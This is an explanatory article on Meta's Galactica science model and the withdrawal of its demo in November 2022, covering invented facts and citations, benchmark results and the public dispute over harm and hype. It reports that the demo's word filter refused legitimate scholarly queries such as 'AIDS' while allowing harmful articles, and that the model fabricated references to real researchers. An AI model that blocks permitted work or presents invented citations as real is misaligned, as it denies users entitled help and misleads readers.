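# Galactica, Meta's science language model, and the withdrawal of its public demo in November 2022

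## What was Galactica, and what happened between 15 and 17 November 2022?

Galactica is a language model for science that Meta, the parent company of Facebook, released on 15 November 2022. Meta AI, the company's research division, had trained it mostly on scientific papers. The release included a public demo at galactica.org, where anyone could type a prompt and get back an article, a formula or code. Within hours, scientists were posting fluent but false articles that the demo had generated, some with references to papers that do not exist. Meta closed the demo on 17 November, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The model stayed online for anyone to download.

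### The model and what Meta wanted from it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It reads and writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single digits. It writes an article by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues gave an example in *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, a piece for the Wikipedia newspaper The Signpost. If a user types "The reason Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada is because", the model will go on to explain the invasion. No step in the process checks whether the invasion happened. Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning fluent text that states something false or invented as if it were fact.

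A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, even if the developer's website shuts down. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, a model card (a document that describes how a model was made and its intended use), lists five sizes: 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 30 billion and 120 billion parameters.

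All five are base models, which means that Meta stopped after the first, general round of training. Developers usually follow this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model on examples of requests with good answers. Without that step, a model continues whatever document the prompt seems to begin. The documentation for the code, Papers with Code's *API for the GALACTICA model*, says that Galactica is "not instruction tuned" and needs the right kind of prompt. To get a paper, the user types "Title:", a title and some authors' names, and the model continues with an abstract. A Wikipedia-style heading produces an encyclopedia article.

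Papers with Code, a team at Meta, built Galactica. The team began in 2018 as a start-up whose website linked machine-learning papers to their code, and Meta bought it in 2019. Its co-founder Ross Taylor led the research on Galactica. In a 2024 podcast interview with Nathan Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor estimated that the Galactica team had seven or eight people, compared with perhaps 200 at OpenAI.

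Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe Galactica's training data in *Galactica*, the paper that accompanied the release. They trained the model on a carefully selected corpus of 106 billion tokens, while the leading general models of the time used 300 billion or more. About 48 million papers supplied 83% of the tokens. Computer code made up 6.9%, reference material 6.5%, scientific databases 2% and filtered text from the open web only 1%. Most language models learn from large amounts of unselected web text. Taylor and colleagues wanted to know whether a selected corpus would work instead, and they made up for its small size by training on the same text several times.

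The larger aim was to replace search engines as the way people access scientific literature. In May 2022 researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone, more than any person could read. Search engines only point to pages that organise this material, such as Wikipedia articles and protein databases, which people have to write and maintain by hand. Taylor and colleagues proposed a model that could "store, combine and reason about" scientific knowledge, and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes itself. They expected this to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

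A search engine returns a document that somebody wrote and that the reader can inspect, whereas Galactica composed a new document from its weights each time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that storing information in weights is less reliable, because a model may "blend information together", and they saw a strong case for adding retrieval (looking up stored documents while answering) in later work. For this project, they chose to test how much a model could do with its weights alone.

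### The promotion and the warnings

The launch post by Papers with Code, which the journalist Tristan Greene (2022) reproduced in The Next Web, said that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems, generate wiki articles, write scientific code and annotate molecules and proteins. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, made a broader claim the same day. He wrote that if a user typed in a text, Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". His post is reproduced in many places, including a blog entry by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work he hypes*.

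Every text that the demo generated came with a warning, quoted in AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*: "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." Taylor later said that the demo had four disclaimers about hallucination, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted. Meta was blunter in the model card, where it cautioned against "production use without safeguards", offered "no guarantees of truthful output", and said that a model trained on good academic text can still hallucinate, especially on obscure and little-cited subjects.

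Meta disclosed the fault, but its warnings did not match its advertising. LeCun promised relevant references, while the model card said that nothing was guaranteed, including citations. JPxG and colleagues found the site's note on limitations at the bottom of a long account of Galactica's merits. A notice also appeared under every text, sound or unsound, so it could not help readers tell which sentences to distrust.

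A year later, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, gave VentureBeat (2023) a different account of the launch. She said it had been "a low-key release" of a research project, never meant as a product, and that people had then formed "a product expectation, like you would use it to actually write your papers". That expectation probably came from LeCun's post. The team also had product plans. According to Taylor's interview with Lambert, it had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor many scientists use to write papers, to build in Galactica as a "co-pilot" that would supply citations on request.

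A paper and a set of weights would have satisfied most researchers. Taylor said the team also opened a public demo because it wanted to be first and would quickly learn what scientists ask a language model, which is useful material for instruction tuning. Taylor and the others suspected that the demo was premature and that people might not be ready for it, particularly under Meta's name, but they decided to take the risk.

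### The timeline

- Tuesday, 15 November. Papers with Code opened its public code repository at 10:30 UTC, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA*, and announced the model and the demo on Twitter. Users were posting odd results before the day was out.

- Wednesday, 16 November. More examples spread, many of them jokes at the model's expense. "Feeling like my job as a scientist is still secure", wrote the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, in one of the posts collected in Voicebot's *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

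- Thursday, 17 November. Meta took the demo down "early Thursday morning", as Vice reported. Papers with Code thanked people for trying it and said that it had "paused the demo for now". LeCun added that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", and closed with "Happy?"

An archived chat narrows down a little when the demo was withdrawn. Users of the proof-checking program Lean were sharing new Galactica output on Thursday 17 November, including an article that turned a well-known mathematics project into an Xbox video game (Xu, Ebner and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). The last of these posts was at 09:50. If the archive uses UTC, as its footer suggests, that was still the middle of the night in the United States, and Vice's "early Thursday morning" is probably American time.

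The demo was open for about 48 hours, from Tuesday to Thursday. Published accounts give either two days or three, depending on whether they subtract the dates or count each calendar day. Three became the common count after MIT Technology Review put "only three days" in a headline, and VentureBeat, The Signpost and The Conversation all used it. Voicebot mistakenly reported that the pause came three days after the first announcement, although its article reproduces the notice, which is dated 17 November.

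### What went offline and what did not

Meta withdrew only the web page. The paper, the code and the weights of all five models stayed public. This confused people at the time, partly because Papers with Code described the models as "available for researchers who want to learn more about the work". Voicebot took that to mean available to researchers who "reach out and ask". Gelman wondered what it could mean to pause a demo while the models remained available.

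Anyone could download Galactica's weights without applying. The launch post gave their location, and they stayed available there after Meta withdrew the demo. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, it required researchers to fill in a form. Asked why, LeCun replied that people had thrown vitriol at Meta the last time it "made an LLM available to everyone", meaning Galactica, VentureBeat reported.

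The weights were still available in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, where the page for the largest version showed 701 downloads in the previous month. Meta offers them under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone copy, share and adapt them with attribution for non-commercial purposes. Microsoft's model catalogue entry *facebook-galactica-125m* (2023) lists the same licence for the smallest version. The code that loads and runs the models is under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Taylor and colleagues wrote that they "open source the model", which fits the code better than the weights, because the usual definition of open source requires that commercial use be allowed. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository's last change as March 2023.

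Most people still lost practical access to the model when the page closed. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, the largest version takes up about 240 gigabytes and needs several data-centre processors, so only laboratories with good hardware, or people prepared to rent it, could easily keep using it. The smallest version runs on an ordinary laptop but has roughly a thousandth of the parameters.

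The withdrawal also removed the only form of Galactica that put a warning under each text and filtered what users typed. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the cautions in the model card. If the worry was that people would mistake the output for science, closing the demo dealt with casual users, but a determined forger could still use the weights.

### Who took the demo down, and why

Papers with Code gave no reason for withdrawing the demo on 17 November beyond its appreciation of "the feedback we have received so far from the community". When Vice asked Meta for comment, the company pointed to that statement.

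LeCun gave a fuller account some days later, in a comment under Gelman's blog entry. He wrote that the team that built Galactica was "so distraught by the reaction" that it decided to withdraw the demo itself, without orders from public relations, marketing or the management of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Gelman had argued that the critics could hardly be blamed for a choice that one of the world's largest companies had made about its own website. LeCun's reply attributes the choice to a handful of researchers rather than the company, but it does not refute Gelman's point about the critics.

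In November 2023, Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had pulled the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Pineau also said that the company had "probably misjudged" what people would expect, and that it had released Galactica without a guide to responsible use, which it had since learned to provide.

These two accounts can both be true. A shaken team may have closed the page partly because it saw that people were taking the output for more than it was. But the accounts differ in emphasis, and each suits the person who gave it. LeCun was defending colleagues against accusations he considered unfair, and he presented the researchers as the injured party. Pineau was speaking for a company that had since released Llama to wide approval, and she described a sensible precaution and a lesson learned. LeCun's account is the better evidence of who made the decision, because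 it is specific and dates from the same period, but there is less evidence of the reason.

Taylor, who was on the team that LeCun says made the decision, has taken responsibility for the launch but has not explained why the demo was withdrawn. In remarks reposted by Willison, Taylor said that the team had been "overstretched" and had released a base model "without checks". When Lambert asked about the episode in 2024, Taylor was unsure about being free to discuss why the demo came down, and said that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons", but did not give them. The remark is hard to reconcile with either public account, because it seems that the team's research lead would have no need to keep quiet about the team's distress or a wish not to mislead people.

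## Why did a model trained on scientific papers invent facts and references?

Users saved enough articles from the brief demo to show how Galactica went wrong. The articles usually had the right format and vocabulary, and many of the names in them were real, but the model had attached those names to the wrong dates, places and events.

### What the demo produced

One example is the Xbox game article in the Lean users' chat archive (Xu, Ebner and colleagues). The mathematician Johan Commelin entered "Liquid Tensor Experiment", the name of a project Commelin had led to check a difficult theorem by computer. Galactica produced an article about a game in which an alien named Rex uses telekinesis to get through eight levels. The article gave a release date of July 2007 and named Liquid Entertainment, a real studio, as the developer. It also called the game the first on the Xbox 360 to use Kinect,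 a motion sensor that Microsoft did not sell until 2010.

Another user asked for a Wikipedia article on bears in space. Al-Sibai reported in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* that Galactica produced one about a Soviet bear called Bars that flew on Sputnik 2. Sputnik 2 actually carried the dog Laika, and Bars was a different Soviet dog, which died in a failed launch in 1960. When JPxG and colleagues requested an article about their own newspaper, The Signpost, Galactica wrote that the newspaper had started out in print, though it has only ever appeared online.

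Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more careful record in *Experiment with GALACTICA* (2022). On the day of the launch, he requested two encyclopedia articles and listed what was right and wrong in each. He first requested an article on an experiment to determine the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. The article instead described Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested general relativity, and included a note telling readers not to confuse the experiment with Gravity Probe B. It correctly connected the physicists Leonard Schiff and Francis Everitt with the project but made up their careers. It described Schiff as a Princeton graduate student in 1960, although he had received his doctorate from MIT in 1937. It also said that NASA cancelled an earlier mission, Gravity Probe A, in 1966, but NASA launched it in 1976.

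Davis's second request was for an article on the transit of Venus, when the planet passes between the Earth and the Sun. The article defined the transit correctly, but dated the first recorded one to 362 BC and credited it to Aristarchus, who was born about fifty years later. As Davis pointed out, nobody could have observed a transit before the invention of the telescope. The article then gave a long list of supposed transits, with one in almost every year for parts of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Real transits come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs.

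Some errors were harder to see. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, asked Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields. It used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. It similarly mixed up two proof languages for one of the Lean users, describing a Lean program built on SSReflect, a library for Coq.

Galactica gave invented references to Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, when he asked how to estimate a realistic 3D figure of a clothed person from a single image or video. According to AI Business, the answer included a paper and a code repository attributed to Albert Pumarola, a researcher at Meta's Reality Labs. Neither exists. Black also received the abstract of a non-existent paper attributed to Thiemo Alldieck, a researcher at Google. Both researchers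 are real and work on this kind of problem, so a reader would have to search for the papers to discover the mistake.

Taylor and colleagues had advised against using Galactica for general knowledge outside science. That advice arguably applies to the bear and newspaper examples, but it does not apply to the questions from Davis, Black and Commelin, which were about physics, astronomy, computer vision and mathematics.

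### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Commelin also typed in "Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean". The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. The demo answered with a short explanation and a definition in Lean's notation. For an odd prime p, the definition amounts to this:

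*If p divides a^p + b^p − c^p, then p divides a, b or c.*

This claim is about divisibility, whereas the theorem is about whether an equation has solutions. The claim is also false. If p = 3, a = 1, b = 4 and c = 2, then a^p + b^p − c^p = 1 + 64 − 8 = 57, which is 3 × 19, but 3 does not divide 1, 4 or 2.

The claim fails for every other odd prime as well. Let a = 1, b = p + 1 and c = 2. By Fermat's little theorem, x^p and x leave the same remainder when divided by p. So a^p + b^p − c^p leaves the same remainder as 1 + (p + 1) − 2 = p, which is zero, but p divides none of a, b and c.

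The wrong statement looks a lot like a correct one. Mathematicians traditionally split Fermat's Last Theorem into two cases, and the first case says that if a^p + b^p = c^p, then p divides a, b or c. The demo's version assumes only that p divides the difference between the two sides, not that they are equal. Whether or not the model got there by altering the correct statement, a number theorist might write the same symbols in roughly that order.

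Lean would not have caught the error, because it checks proofs and the demo had supplied only a definition, which can state something false. The code also allowed p to be any natural number, although the explanation limited the claim to odd primes.

### Why prediction produces falsehoods

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. The training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next, minimising the sum, over the whole corpus, of −log P(next token | preceding tokens). This sum doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence that resembles what scientists write can score as well as a true one.

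The difference hardly matters for famous facts. A corpus of 48 million papers contains the best-known equations many times over, almost always in their correct form, so the most probable continuation is also the right one. But while the model had presumably read thousands of sentences about physicists receiving doctorates, few or none of them were about Schiff's. It had learned how such sentences are written much better than it had learned the details of his doctorate, and a base model will usually complete the sentence anyway, with a plausible year and university.

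Errors also build on one another, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Once an article has introduced the Liquid Tensor Experiment as a video game, it is likely to continue with a developer, a publisher and a release date. Similarly, after a list of thirty years, the most likely next item is another year, regardless of Venus's actual movements.

Some of Galactica's errors began with a false premise in the user's prompt. About 6 million of the documents in its corpus were Wikipedia articles, and an article with a title like "Bears in space" would normally be about bears that had been to space. Given such a title, the model wrote as if the premise were true. It did the same with the harmful premises that some users tried.

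Meta selected the training text carefully, including by filtering low-impact journals out of one of the main sources, but the model still invented facts and references, as Meta had warned in the model card. The choice of text may even have made the falsehoods more convincing. Snoswell and Burgess noted that published papers lean towards certainty and positive results, so a model that imitates them will sound confident.

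The demo lacked two additions that might have helped. The first was instruction tuning, which can teach a model to question a premise or admit when it does not know. Taylor and colleagues had mixed some worked tasks, such as questions with answers and texts with summaries, into the general training, but these made up only 0.3% of the tokens. They wrote that they did not consider this a replacement for instruction tuning, which they left for later work.

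The second was retrieval, which would have let the model take a date or a title from a stored document. Several retrieval systems existed by 2022, and Taylor and colleagues noted that they can use smaller models but need a search system. A model can still misread the documents it retrieves, but a simple search would have shown that there was no such paper by Pumarola.

### How Galactica wrote references

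When Taylor and colleagues prepared Galactica's training papers, they replaced each citation with the cited paper's title and its first author's surname, placed between an opening and a closing marker. For example, a sentence about long short-term memory, a type of neural network, would contain "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between the two markers. After training, a user who wanted a citation could type a sentence followed by the opening marker, and the model would write a title and a surname.

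Galactica wrote references one token at a time, like the rest of its text, rather than picking them from a list of existing papers. If it had learned a title well, it would reproduce it. If not, it could make up a title from words that suited the subject and add the name of a researcher in that field. That is probably why it credited Pumarola and Alldieck with papers they never wrote.

Taylor and colleagues had considered the alternative of giving every paper an identification code of letters and digits. To compare the two approaches, they trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on each. They then gave each model the names of 1,705 machine-learning methods and asked for the paper that introduced each one. They sorted the answers into correct, hallucinated (no such paper) and incorrect (apparently a real paper but the wrong one), and grouped them by how often the dataset cited the right paper.

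| Times cited | Titles: correct | Titles: invented | Titles: wrong paper | Codes: correct | Codes: invented | Codes: wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| 2–4 | 30.4% | 38.6% | 31.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 86.7% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 58.2% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

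The model was right more often with titles than with codes, except for the most cited papers, where the two methods tied. But with titles, it invented a reference more than half the time when a paper had been cited only once. With codes, it almost never invented one, probably because a code has no meaning that would help it make up a plausible new one, but for rarely cited papers it nearly always gave the wrong paper. A second test, on 4,735 datasets, showed a similar pattern, with somewhat more invented answers. With titles, 62.5% of the answers were invented for papers cited once, and 6.1% were invented even for papers cited 500 times or more.

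Taylor and colleagues chose to have Galactica cite papers by title, and reported that titles were more accurate but, in smaller models, more prone to hallucination. They published rates of invented references only for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the rate for the largest model may well have been lower. Still, before the launch the team had measured the fault Black ran into and knew it was worst for obscure papers. Most scientific papers are obscure, and researchers are more likely to need help finding those than finding famous ones.

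Taylor and colleagues report how often the full-size model, with 120 billion parameters, predicted the correct citation in three tests. In two of them, the model had to name the paper that had introduced a concept. In the third, it read a passage from a real paper up to a citation and had to name the cited work. The researchers compared the results with those of an ordinary keyword search and a search by meaning that they had tuned on 10 million examples.

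| Test | Items | Galactica 120B | Keyword search | Tuned search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning concepts | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Passages from papers | 1,869 | 36.6% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

Galactica beat both kinds of search by a wide margin, and its accuracy rose steadily with size. The third test most closely resembles helping someone write a paper. Galactica scored 36.6% on it, so about four in ten citations matched the original author's choice. The other six were not necessarily invented, since the model may have named a different real paper, perhaps even a suitable one. But a search engine can only return papers in its index, so even its wrong results are real documents.

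The demo was also harder than the test, in which a scientist had written each passage with an existing paper in mind. When the demo generated a whole article, the model wrote the passages too, and no real paper could support a passage about something that did not exist.

Taylor and colleagues used Galactica to suggest missing citations for their own paper, which was sensible because they knew the literature and could check each suggestion. But even the sample texts they chose for the appendix include a survey of self-supervised learning in which Galactica dates Rich Caruana's well-known work on multi-task learning to 2017 instead of 1997.

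### How the model could do well on tests

Some of Galactica's benchmark results were excellent for 2022, although later models have scored much higher. In one test, Taylor and colleagues gave the model the names of 434 popular equations and checked by hand whether it wrote them correctly. The largest version got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 20.4%, while Google's much larger PaLM scored 8.8%. It also set records on two medical question sets, scoring 77.6% on PubMedQA and 52.9% on MedMCQA.

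These scores are compatible with the failures in the demo. The equations were popular ones, which are the easiest facts to learn by prediction. The score on MATH was a record for a general base model, but about four in five answers were still wrong. The training data also included practice questions from the same two sets as the medical questions. Taylor and colleagues marked such results clearly and acknowledged that they had not separated the effect of these questions from that of the scientific corpus.

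The model did much worse on less familiar facts. When Taylor and colleagues tested it, it named the correct constellation for a galaxy cluster 24.2% of the time and the correct group for a mineral 29.4% of the time. It scored 8.0% on a collection of biomedical facts, although they suspected that the wording of the questions was partly responsible. General models mostly did no better, so these scores could count as progress, but they would be too low for a scientist relying on an article about galaxy clusters.

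An article also has to get many things right at once. If it contains twenty factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that they are all correct is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A model can therefore do very well on single questions and still make at least one error in most of its articles.

The most relevant benchmark was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. According to *LoFiT* (2024), each question in the version that Taylor and colleagues used has one correct answer, and the wrong ones reflect common misconceptions. The model is scored on which answer it assigns the highest probability, not on text it writes. Galactica scored 26%. Random guessing would score between 20% and 25%, since each question has four or five options according to *No One Size Fits All* (2026).

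That was still better than two larger general models, OPT (21%) and BLOOM (19%). Taylor and colleagues called the absolute performance low and concluded that poor training data could not be the only reason language models struggle with this test. The result fits the way such models work, because a misconception that people often repeat can be a more probable sentence than the truth.

In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA scores support this slightly, but they measure how well a model chooses between ready-made answers, which is a different task from writing an article. Taylor and colleagues did not compare how often Galactica and other models invented things in free text, so the published results do not show whether Pineau is right.

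Taylor and colleagues considered the problem unsolved. In their plans for future work, they wrote that even as models improve, "we need assurances that their generations are correct and factual", and they called a verification layer critical for any production use. They also expected that even larger models would need retrieval for fine-grained facts, such as the sequence of a particular protein. They warned that the largest model was still biased towards citing popular papers and would probably need additional tools before production use. The demo went online without a verification layer, retrieval or additional citation tools.

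## What did the critics object to, and how did LeCun and the developers answer?

Meta had admitted in print that Galactica produced made-up content, so critics and defenders largely agreed about what the model did. They disagreed about how much harm it could do and about what Meta had led people to expect. Most of Meta's replies came from LeCun, first on Twitter and then in the comments under Gelman's blog post.

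### Errors that sound authoritative

Michael Black asked the demo about subjects he knew well and wrote that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) describes his fear that generated text would slip into real submissions and be hard to detect because it was grammatical and felt real. Researchers would be cited for papers they had never written, and other authors would copy those citations. Black called this an era of "deep scientific fakes". He thought a warning about hallucination would not solve the problem, because nobody could withdraw the text once it was in circulation.

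On the evening of the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related complaint in *A Few Words About Bullshit*. He borrowed the writer Douglas Hofstadter's comparison of a mixture of sound and crazy ideas to good food blended with dog excrement. Readers soon throw away an article that is wrong throughout, but Marcus worried that Galactica mixed truth and invention too finely for anyone to separate them. According to *Who killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024), he judged that about 85% of what it wrote about him was false, including his birthday, education and research interests.

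LeCun replied that the critics had misunderstood what kind of tool Galactica was. He compared it to driver assistance, writing that it would not write a paper automatically but would "greatly reduce your cognitive load" while you wrote one. Under Gelman's entry, he called it a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what an author is likely to type next. When the software engineer Grady Booch called Galactica dangerous and unethical, LeCun asked whether the same was true of a predictive keyboard or automatic emergency braking.

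This is a reasonable defence of a tool for experts. Someone who knows a subject can reject a bad sentence, and Snoswell and Burgess allowed that Galactica might serve as "fancy autocomplete" for people competent in the area. But Meta had also promoted it as a way to explain technical papers in plain language. Snoswell and Burgess pointed out that readers gain nothing from an explanation if they must already be experts to check it. In making this defence, LeCun therefore gave up most of Meta's goal for the model, which was to give people a new way to access scientific knowledge.

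It is also uncertain how much the experts would have gained. In *Stochastic Parrot Galactica* (2022), a recorded discussion between the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender asked whether Meta had run any user studies. She doubted that a tired researcher, writing in a second language just before a deadline, would notice when the generated text misstated their ideas. Hanna gave the example of a table of statistical results with invented numbers, where checking each number would be more work than starting from scratch.

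LeCun's comparison to a phone keyboard works best when the output is easy to check, such as a formula the writer already knows or a short piece of code the writer can run. A writer can judge a keyboard's one-word suggestion at a glance, but has to do a search to check a plausible reference.

LeCun was also describing a more modest tool than the one Meta had put online. His own launch post had promised that Galactica would generate a paper, and Gelman told him that the post had given exactly that impression. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, LeCun also told Ernest Davis that the model was not meant for the quick trials people were sharing. Davis answered that if the developers did not want people to submit titles for wiki articles, the demo's home page should not invite them to.

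### Selling a text predictor as a route to knowledge

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, objected mainly to how Meta presented the model. He wrote that it "pretends to be a portal to knowledge" but was really a "random bullshit generator". In CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022), he compared the demo to a game in which a player starts a sentence and autocomplete fills in the rest of the story.

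Bender argued more generally that a language model has no information beyond the distribution of word forms in its training text. She thought Meta had mistaken the form of research, the papers, for its content. Bender and Hanna also noted that the demo's website told visitors they could explore the literature and ask scientific questions, and qualified these claims only in the fine print on limitations.

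Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, had written a paper with Bender in March 2022 against using language models as search engines. They argued that a search system should give people several ways to interact with information and make sense of it, not just generate an answer. Shah told MIT Technology Review (*Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online*, 2022) that language models look magical in demonstrations but "in principle" cannot work the way people hype them.

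These objections combine a claim about Galactica's marketing with a claim about what any language model could ever do. The second claim is much harder to defend, and Taylor described some evidence against it to Lambert. Galactica could translate SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, into the chemical's standard name, although the team had not explicitly optimised it for that task. The researchers looked at the model's attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when predicting the next one. They saw that when the model produced a piece of the name, such as "amino", its attention was on the matching part of the molecule. Taylor found this ironic because critics were calling the model "ungrounded".

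A model that had learned only which words tend to appear together would be unlikely to do this. Galactica had picked up some of the structure that the notation represents. But both the notation and the name are text, and matching them does not show whether a paper exists or when a physicist got his doctorate. Taylor's example weakens Bender's general claim but does not affect Bergstrom's complaint about the marketing. Gelman took a similar middle position, writing that something can be "simultaneously over-hyped and still very impressive".

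LeCun and Pineau answered that Galactica was a research project, not a product. LeCun said that Meta had put up the demo so that people could try the model, find weaknesses and give feedback. Gizmodo reported that a Meta spokesperson had told CNET that Galactica was "not a source of truth" but exploratory research with "no product plans". Some users did not treat it as a source of truth. The Princeton astrophysicist Miles Cranmer welcomed the model but told MIT Technology Review that people should never trust its output as it stood, and should treat it like an advanced search of incomplete secondary sources.

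The spokesperson's statement is inconsistent with the agreement with Overleaf that Taylor described to Lambert. Even without such an agreement, visitors could judge only by what they saw. In a 2024 exchange with LeCun, Black asked whether the public really distinguishes a demo from a product when it comes from Meta, "has a slick website, and is heavily hyped". Black did not object to the research itself. Naik reported that he approved of Meta leaving the weights online because that made Galactica look like a research prototype again. Galactica was a research project, as LeCun said, but Meta had advertised it as something that already worked.

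### Harmful prompts and the topic filter

Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, tested how the demo responded to harmful requests. It produced well-written articles on the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. The demo also gave instructions for making napalm, which Greene noted were incorrect.

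The demo refused queries on some subjects with large scholarly literatures. The computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "critical race theory", "racism" or "AIDS". The page displayed a message that the query had not passed the content filters and asked the user to "keep in mind this is a scientific language model". Agnew said finding this took five minutes, and called the release "lazy, negligent, unsafe", in a post that Bender and Hanna read out. According to Voicebot, other users found that the filter rejected queries about naked mole rats but allowed instructions for a fertiliser bomb.

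Both failures are to be expected from a filter that looks for particular words. Such a filter cannot distinguish an insult from a medical question, so it blocks an epidemiologist who types "AIDS". It also allows a request about eating crushed glass, because the request contains no offensive word. Taylor confirmed to Lambert that the team had used such a filter. He said that the false positives caused their own backlash, so developers would be criticized either way. That is fair about word lists, but a short trial with researchers from a few disciplines would probably have found Agnew's examples before the launch.

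Agnew inferred that Meta had not done even a basic ethics review. That goes too far, because the developers had tested the model for stereotypes and toxic language and reported in the model card that it was substantially less toxic than other large models. Those results are compatible with Greene's findings, since an article can recommend something vile in the calm language of a journal. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks urged Meta to add filters against misuse and to test its models for such hazards before release. He told CNET that Meta's AI division, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no safety team.

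LeCun thought the examples showed little, and by 18 November he was repeatedly asking where the harm was. He argued that someone who wanted to spread hatred could already write it themselves, and would have to get round the filters to do it with Galactica. He told Gelman that condemning the model over the crushed-glass article was like banning kitchen knives because people can stab others with them.

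His question about harm was a good one, because the model should be compared with what a malicious person could do without it. Bender answered that Galactica could produce such text in bulk and make it sound scientific. Hanna pointed to a man in Palestine whom Israeli authorities detained after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as a threat. Automatic text did harm him, although the software was a translator and nobody had asked it for anything harmful. Nobody produced a case of Galactica itself hurting someone, but such a case would have been surprising after two days.

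The knife analogy is weaker than the question, because the person at risk is often a reader who never used the tool. Someone holding a knife and everyone nearby know what it is, but a person who comes across a generated article on the health benefits of crushed glass has not seen the prompt and may take the article for research.

Gelman objected to a different part of LeCun's argument. He wrote that if Meta had put up the demo so that people could find its weaknesses, then prompts about crushed glass and antisemitism were legitimate ways to do that. He could not see what it would mean to "abuse" a model in that setting. If someone used Stan, the statistical software he helped develop, to aim machine guns from drones, he would not call that abusing Stan, but he would have to admit that people could use Stan for bad things. Gelman said he had no idea whether Galactica's harms outweighed its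 benefits. He was right on the narrower matter of testing, because a developer who asks outsiders to look for faults cannot also require them to use the tool only as intended.

Bender was also dissatisfied with some of her fellow critics. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper she co-wrote, had warned that language models would spread toxic text and reinforce discrimination. Black's warnings seemed to her to make many of the same points. She suspected that some scientists had become alarmed only when the threat was to science.

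### Who was to blame for the loss of the demo?

In his parting remark, LeCun wrote of people "casually misusing" the demo and asked "Happy?", which put the blame on the critics. He also approvingly shared a post telling Marcus that people like him had "abused the model and misrepresented it". Gelman replied that Marcus did not work for Meta and that the company had made its own choice. He asked what LeCun would have preferred, since surely LeCun did not want outsiders to keep quiet so that a company would leave its demo online. Gelman himself wanted Meta to put the demo back.

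LeCun was more measured when he joined the discussion. He said that some criticisms had been informative, and that others had overestimated the risks and undervalued the benefits. He called it "completely uncalled for and unfair" to accuse his colleagues of bad intentions or unethical behavior. He also complained that most critics had never tried the model and had only read other people's tweets. Gelman agreed that such piling on was annoying, but pointed out that with the demo gone, new people could judge the model only from what others said about it. He accepted LeCun's statement that the research team had decided to withdraw the demo, and thought this was one more reason not to blame the critics.

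LeCun's complaint about tone was fair in the case of Agnew, who judged the developers' conduct "lazy, negligent" without knowing what they had done before the launch. But it does not apply to Black, who had tested the model and who applauded the project's ambition while warning against the hype, or to Davis, who had listed what Galactica got right and wrong.

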